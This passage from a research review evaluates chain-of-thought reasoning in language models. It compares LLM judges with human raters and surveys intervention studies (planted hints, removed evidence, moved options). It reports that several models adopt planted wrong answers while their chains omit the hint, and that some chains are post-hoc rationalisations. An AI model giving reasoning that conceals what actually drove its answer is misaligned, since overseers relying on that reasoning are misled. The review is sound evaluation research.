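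Another option is to tell the judge about its bias. Murugaboopathy and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a short summary of where it had been too strict and had it grade again. The gap between its share of sound steps and the human share fell from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9. But on a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The feedback made the judge more lenient but not much better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. The labels may be part of the problem, since the researchers counted steps that annotators had called neutral as unsound. Feedback can also make the judge's total less accurate, as it did on one set of web tasks, where the total had been almost exactly right before feedback and was off by 38.6 points afterward.

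### Dividing the work

A study could combine blinded raters and a judge as follows:

1. **Have the raters score a random sample of every model's chains**, without seeing the judge's labels. If the judge is as good as the one in the alignment study, 200 chains from a large set are enough to estimate the share of consistent chains to within about 4 percentage points.
2. **Compare the judge with the raters separately for each dimension and each model.** A judge may be good at alignment and poor at inference quality, in which case people should rate all the inferences that count towards the result. If it is stricter with one model than another, a single correction for both would leave the comparison biased.
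3. **Let the judge label the remaining chains**, and correct its totals with the human sample. Individual labels stay uncorrected, so they shouldn't determine whether anyone acts on a particular chain.
4. **Have people review what the judge flags, and a random sample of what it passes.** In the alignment study, reviewing the 208 flagged outputs would have removed 41 false alarms and left only 8 errors among the 600. Reviewers shouldn't know which chains the judge flagged.
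5. **Recalibrate when something changes.** Murugaboopathy and colleagues warn that a judge's bias profile can become outdated with a new subject, a new kind of step or a revised prompt. If only the judge or its prompt has changed, researchers can rerun it on chains that people have already rated. If the rated model has changed, they need new human ratings, because the old chains can't show how the judge will respond to the new model's writing.

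## What a reader cannot learn from the text alone

Human raters and model judges work from the text, so they can give a reasoning chain full marks on all three dimensions even if it omits what led the model to its answer. In the sound version of the kidney chain, for example, the reasoning supports contrast and the final answer is "contrast". Suppose the prompt also contained the line "The consultant suspects contrast", and the model would have answered "dehydration" without it. The chain would still deserve full marks, although it doesn't mention the line that changed the model's answer.

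To detect this, researchers have to change something and run the model again, which transcript checks such as Santano's don't do.

### Planting hints, removing evidence and moving options

| Intervention | What researchers do | Sign that the chain may not be causally faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a hint | Add a suggested answer to the prompt, often a wrong one | The model switches to that answer, but its chain doesn't mention the suggestion |
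| Removing a step | Delete a step, or the evidence it cites, and ask again | The answer stays the same |
| Moving the options | Put the right answer in the same position in every worked example, then move it | The model chooses by position, but its chain argues from the facts |

Afolabi and colleagues used versions of all three in experiments they ran alongside the ratings by physicians and laypeople. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These models are from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

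Hints had by far the largest effect. When the prompt ended with a statement that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Following the hint isn't necessarily bad reasoning, since being told that an answer is correct is some reason to believe it. But ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, so a reader could rarely learn about it from their reasoning. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. The researchers used software to search for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle mentions.

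To test the steps, Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the words in the question that each step relied on. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This removes evidence from the question rather than a step from the chain of reasoning. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they interpret as a sign that many steps were rationalizations. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who cites a fever, a cough and an X-ray would probably still diagnose pneumonia without the fever, and that wouldn't make the explanation false.

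The removals did slightly more harm than good, since overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they compared the share of wrong answers corrected with the share of right answers spoiled. Each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers and 86 to 92 right ones, so spoiling a smaller share of the right answers could still outweigh the corrections.

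The models never mentioned option position in their explanations, but it had almost no effect on their answers. After three examples in which the right answer was always B, they wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time.

### Sound reasoning that leaves out the decisive fact

The hint results don't show whether the chains looked sound. In *Correct but Incomplete* (European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026), Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie checked this for six small open models. They used questions on science, arithmetic and general facts, with the right answer included in the prompt as the user's guess. The first author then read 30 chains per model, 180 in all, from cases where the model's answer changed from wrong to right.

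Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the chains didn't acknowledge the guess, and 37% to 59% of those were still logically valid. In total, 173 chains omitted the guess and 87 of them were valid, so about half of all the chains would probably have passed a rating of inference quality and alignment. Raters who see the question without the surrounding prompt, as recommended earlier for blinding, could not notice that the guess was missing.

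Richards and colleagues present this as proof that such chains exist, not as an estimate of how common they are in normal use. Even the claim that the guess produced all 180 answers is doubtful. Without the guess, every model scored between 10% and 43.5% on yes/no questions, which is worse than chance. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been in a format that the scoring software couldn't read, and any change to the prompt might have fixed that. A control prompt with an irrelevant comment would have helped settle this.

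Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful. If the hint changed the model's reasoning and that reasoning led to the answer, the chain could be incomplete but still describe part of the cause. They tested this on small Llama and Gemma models, using chains that didn't mention a hint. When they replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the model seems to have relied on the chain.

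Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma mentioned a hint attributed to a professor at least once on nearly 90% of questions. They take this as evidence of incompleteness, but a reader normally sees only one chain, which may be unlikely to mention the hint. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 independent attempts would include a mention 89% of the time. Extra attempts barely increased the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in metadata or shown by black squares.

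A hint can also make the reasoning chain largely irrelevant to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step and had it finish the response 50 times. A step counted as consequential if it clearly changed how often the model reached its original answer. On 100 moral dilemmas, 58% of a small Qwen model's chains had at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did, so the answer was usually fixed before the model wrote the first step. Whether a hint affects the answer through the chain or independently of it therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

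### Asking people which step mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which of the written steps influenced the model. They used 30 reasoning chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school mathematics problems.

The researchers first measured which sentences influenced later ones. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. They turned off random sampling, so only the deletion could change the result. Another model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant that it hadn't. They left out the cases in between.

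From these results, they built 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a reasoning chain up to the target sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences would change the target if removed. As a clue, participants also saw how the target would begin after the deletion. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the top scorers earned a bonus.

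Participants averaged 29%, and guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a technical background did no better, nor did those who knew about AI reasoning text or spent longer on a question.

Pooling their judgements helped only a little. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of them (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions. With so few questions, the 95% interval is about 23% to 59%, so the majority may have done no better than chance. Participants did agree with each other far more than they would have by chance, but the connection many of them saw between sentences was usually wrong.

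The average hides a large difference between the models. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek's chains and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. One of the paper's examples suggests why. In a problem about a runner, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates that fact from the problem, and a careful reader would probably choose it, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the restated fact probably made no difference because the model could still read it in the problem, while removing the filler sentence changed what the model wrote afterward.

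The test measures what changes the model's next sentence, which can differ from what supports it. Participants can therefore score low even if they understood the argument. A rater who says that the restated fact supports the target is right about the text, but would be wrong to conclude that the model needed the restatement. The models solved these problems every time, so harder ones might give different results.

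Software also has trouble judging from the text alone how much a sentence matters. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a model working on a geometry problem twice considers that it may have made an error, in two sentences that look equally important. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. The second time, it finds a sign error and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

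Du and colleagues trained models to identify the consequential steps in mathematics solutions, which made up fewer than 2% of all steps. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the models' most confident choices were correct, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. In solutions with right answers, only 8% to 16% were correct, although the maximum was about 72%. Solutions with wrong answers may be easier because the model that wrote them often invents the answer in the last step. The study used small models and no human readers, but it suggests that the text of a successful solution contains few clues to which steps mattered.

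### Labelling causal faithfulness from the text

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless had people label causal faithfulness by reading chains of thought. Two experts in language-model reasoning marked more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. The questions covered logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, and the experts were told to ignore whether the answers were correct.

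The experts looked for two causes of unfaithfulness. In "post-hoc reasoning", the model argues for an answer it has already chosen. In a "spurious reasoning chain", the steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. Shen and colleagues divided these causes into eight visible signs. The most common were skipped steps (24%) and explanations that focus on the chosen answer and neglect the others (20%).

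Cohen's kappa was 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects, measured after the experts had discussed their disagreements, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. These values are high for a property that nobody can observe, but because of that process they can't be compared with the independent ratings discussed earlier.

Even if two people working independently agreed perfectly, that would show only that they recognize the same signs, not that the signs reveal what caused the model's answer. The rubric above already covers most of these signs, because skipped steps, weak justifications and unexplained changes of conclusion are faults of inference quality. In one example, an expert gave the label because the chain "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a guess about how the model works.

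Shen and colleagues also compared the labels with automatic tests. On logic questions answered by a Llama model, a model judge identified the unfaithful chains with an F1 of 77.7. A test that removed steps scored 27.6, which is worse than labelling at random (35.4). They conclude that judges are better at detecting unfaithfulness. However, the judge read the same text as the experts and looked for similar signs, so it should match their labels better than a test that measures something else. The step-removal test's low score could mean that the test is bad, that the labels don't track what caused the answer, or both. Shen and colleagues leave to future work whether their signs correspond to the model's actual decision process.

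Until someone tests these chains by intervention, it is safer to read "unfaithful" in this dataset as "shows signs of rationalization". Such signs are a good reason to run that test. A "faithful" label is weaker evidence, because the 87 valid chains in Richards and colleagues' study might have shown none of the signs.

### Three classifiers, three rates

Intervention doesn't remove the need for judgement, because someone still has to decide whether a chain acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 chains from 12 open models, all from cases in which the model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. Young then applied three classifiers to the same chains:

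- **A phrase search**, with 38 patterns such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4%.
- **The phrase search plus a panel of three models**, which voted on chains without a matching phrase, found it in 82.6%.
- **Claude Sonnet 4**, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%.

The gap depended on the type of hint. For opinions attributed to someone such as a professor, the search-plus-panel method found acknowledgement in 97.3% of chains and Sonnet in 53.9%. They disagreed on 885 of these chains, and Sonnet was stricter in 883. For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, the rates were 2.9 percentage points apart. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the search and panel but seventh with Sonnet.

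Most of the disagreement is about chains that mention the hint but present the same answer as independently reached. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for causal faithfulness, because these models had changed their answers to match the hint, so the stated independence is probably false in most cases. But readers can at least learn from a mention that the hint was there. Researchers could record "mentions the hint" and "gives the hint as a reason" separately.

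Young had no human labels, so nobody knows which classifier's judgments are closest to those of careful readers. The results also make it unwise to compare acknowledgement rates across the studies above, because they measured acknowledgement differently. Afolabi and colleagues used a phrase search, while Richards and colleagues had a person decide whether the guess was credited in the chain.

### Whether the cause matters to the reader

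One response to this evidence is to stop presenting chains as explanations. Richards and colleagues argue that chains can't serve as auditable evidence of reasoning, even when they are correct. An examiner can infer a student's ability from a few worked problems, but only if the student used the written steps to get the answer. If a model didn't use its written steps, sound reasoning on 40 cases is weak evidence of how it will handle the next one. Richards and colleagues prefer records of a system's actions, such as searches and calculations. Those are better evidence, although a logged search shows only that the search took place, not that the model used the result.

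Another response is that a model's written reasoning matters to anyone who relies on it, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning lists a patient's blood pressure as low when the note records it as normal, a doctor who relies on it may give the wrong treatment. Sound reasoning is also useful either way, because the doctor can check it against the note.

These positions conflict only if someone uses the same rating for both purposes. A hospital deciding whether a chain can go into a patient's record needs to know its source faithfulness and alignment. Before trusting the model with new patients, the hospital needs to find out what the model's answers depend on. That requires an intervention, such as deleting "Contrast given on day 1" from the kidney note and checking whether the model still answers "contrast".

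*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) treats reasoning chains as aids for readers checking an answer, not as records of what the model did. The researchers had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and present each solution in six formats. All the solutions had correct answers. The researchers then inserted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of them.

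Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, took part. For the error task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, in random order and with errors in only some of them. They had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none.

| Format | Found the inserted error | Reported an error in a sound solution | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
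| Plain step-by-step chain | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common result of several chains | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Participants did best with the plain chain and said they would rely on it most, giving it 4.04 out of 5, but slightly more of them preferred the format with a plan. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't reliably show which format helps them check an answer. This suggests that a rating study should ask models for plain numbered steps and test any more elaborate layout in a pilot.

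The comparison between formats is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Each person judged one solution per format, so each row rests on at most 50 judgements, split between faulty and sound solutions. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could come from as few as 2 of 26 and 5 of 24 judgements, and that difference could easily be chance. The gap in finding errors between the plain chain and the plan is probably too large to be chance, but the researchers inserted the errors into each format separately, and some may have been easier to spot.

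Lim and colleagues' participants found 95.5% of the errors in plain chains, while Levy and colleagues' participants identified only 29% of the influential sentences. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Lim and colleagues' solutions averaged only about four steps. But both studies used grade-school mathematics and readers without special training, and these readers were much better at checking what a chain said than at telling which parts of it the model had used.
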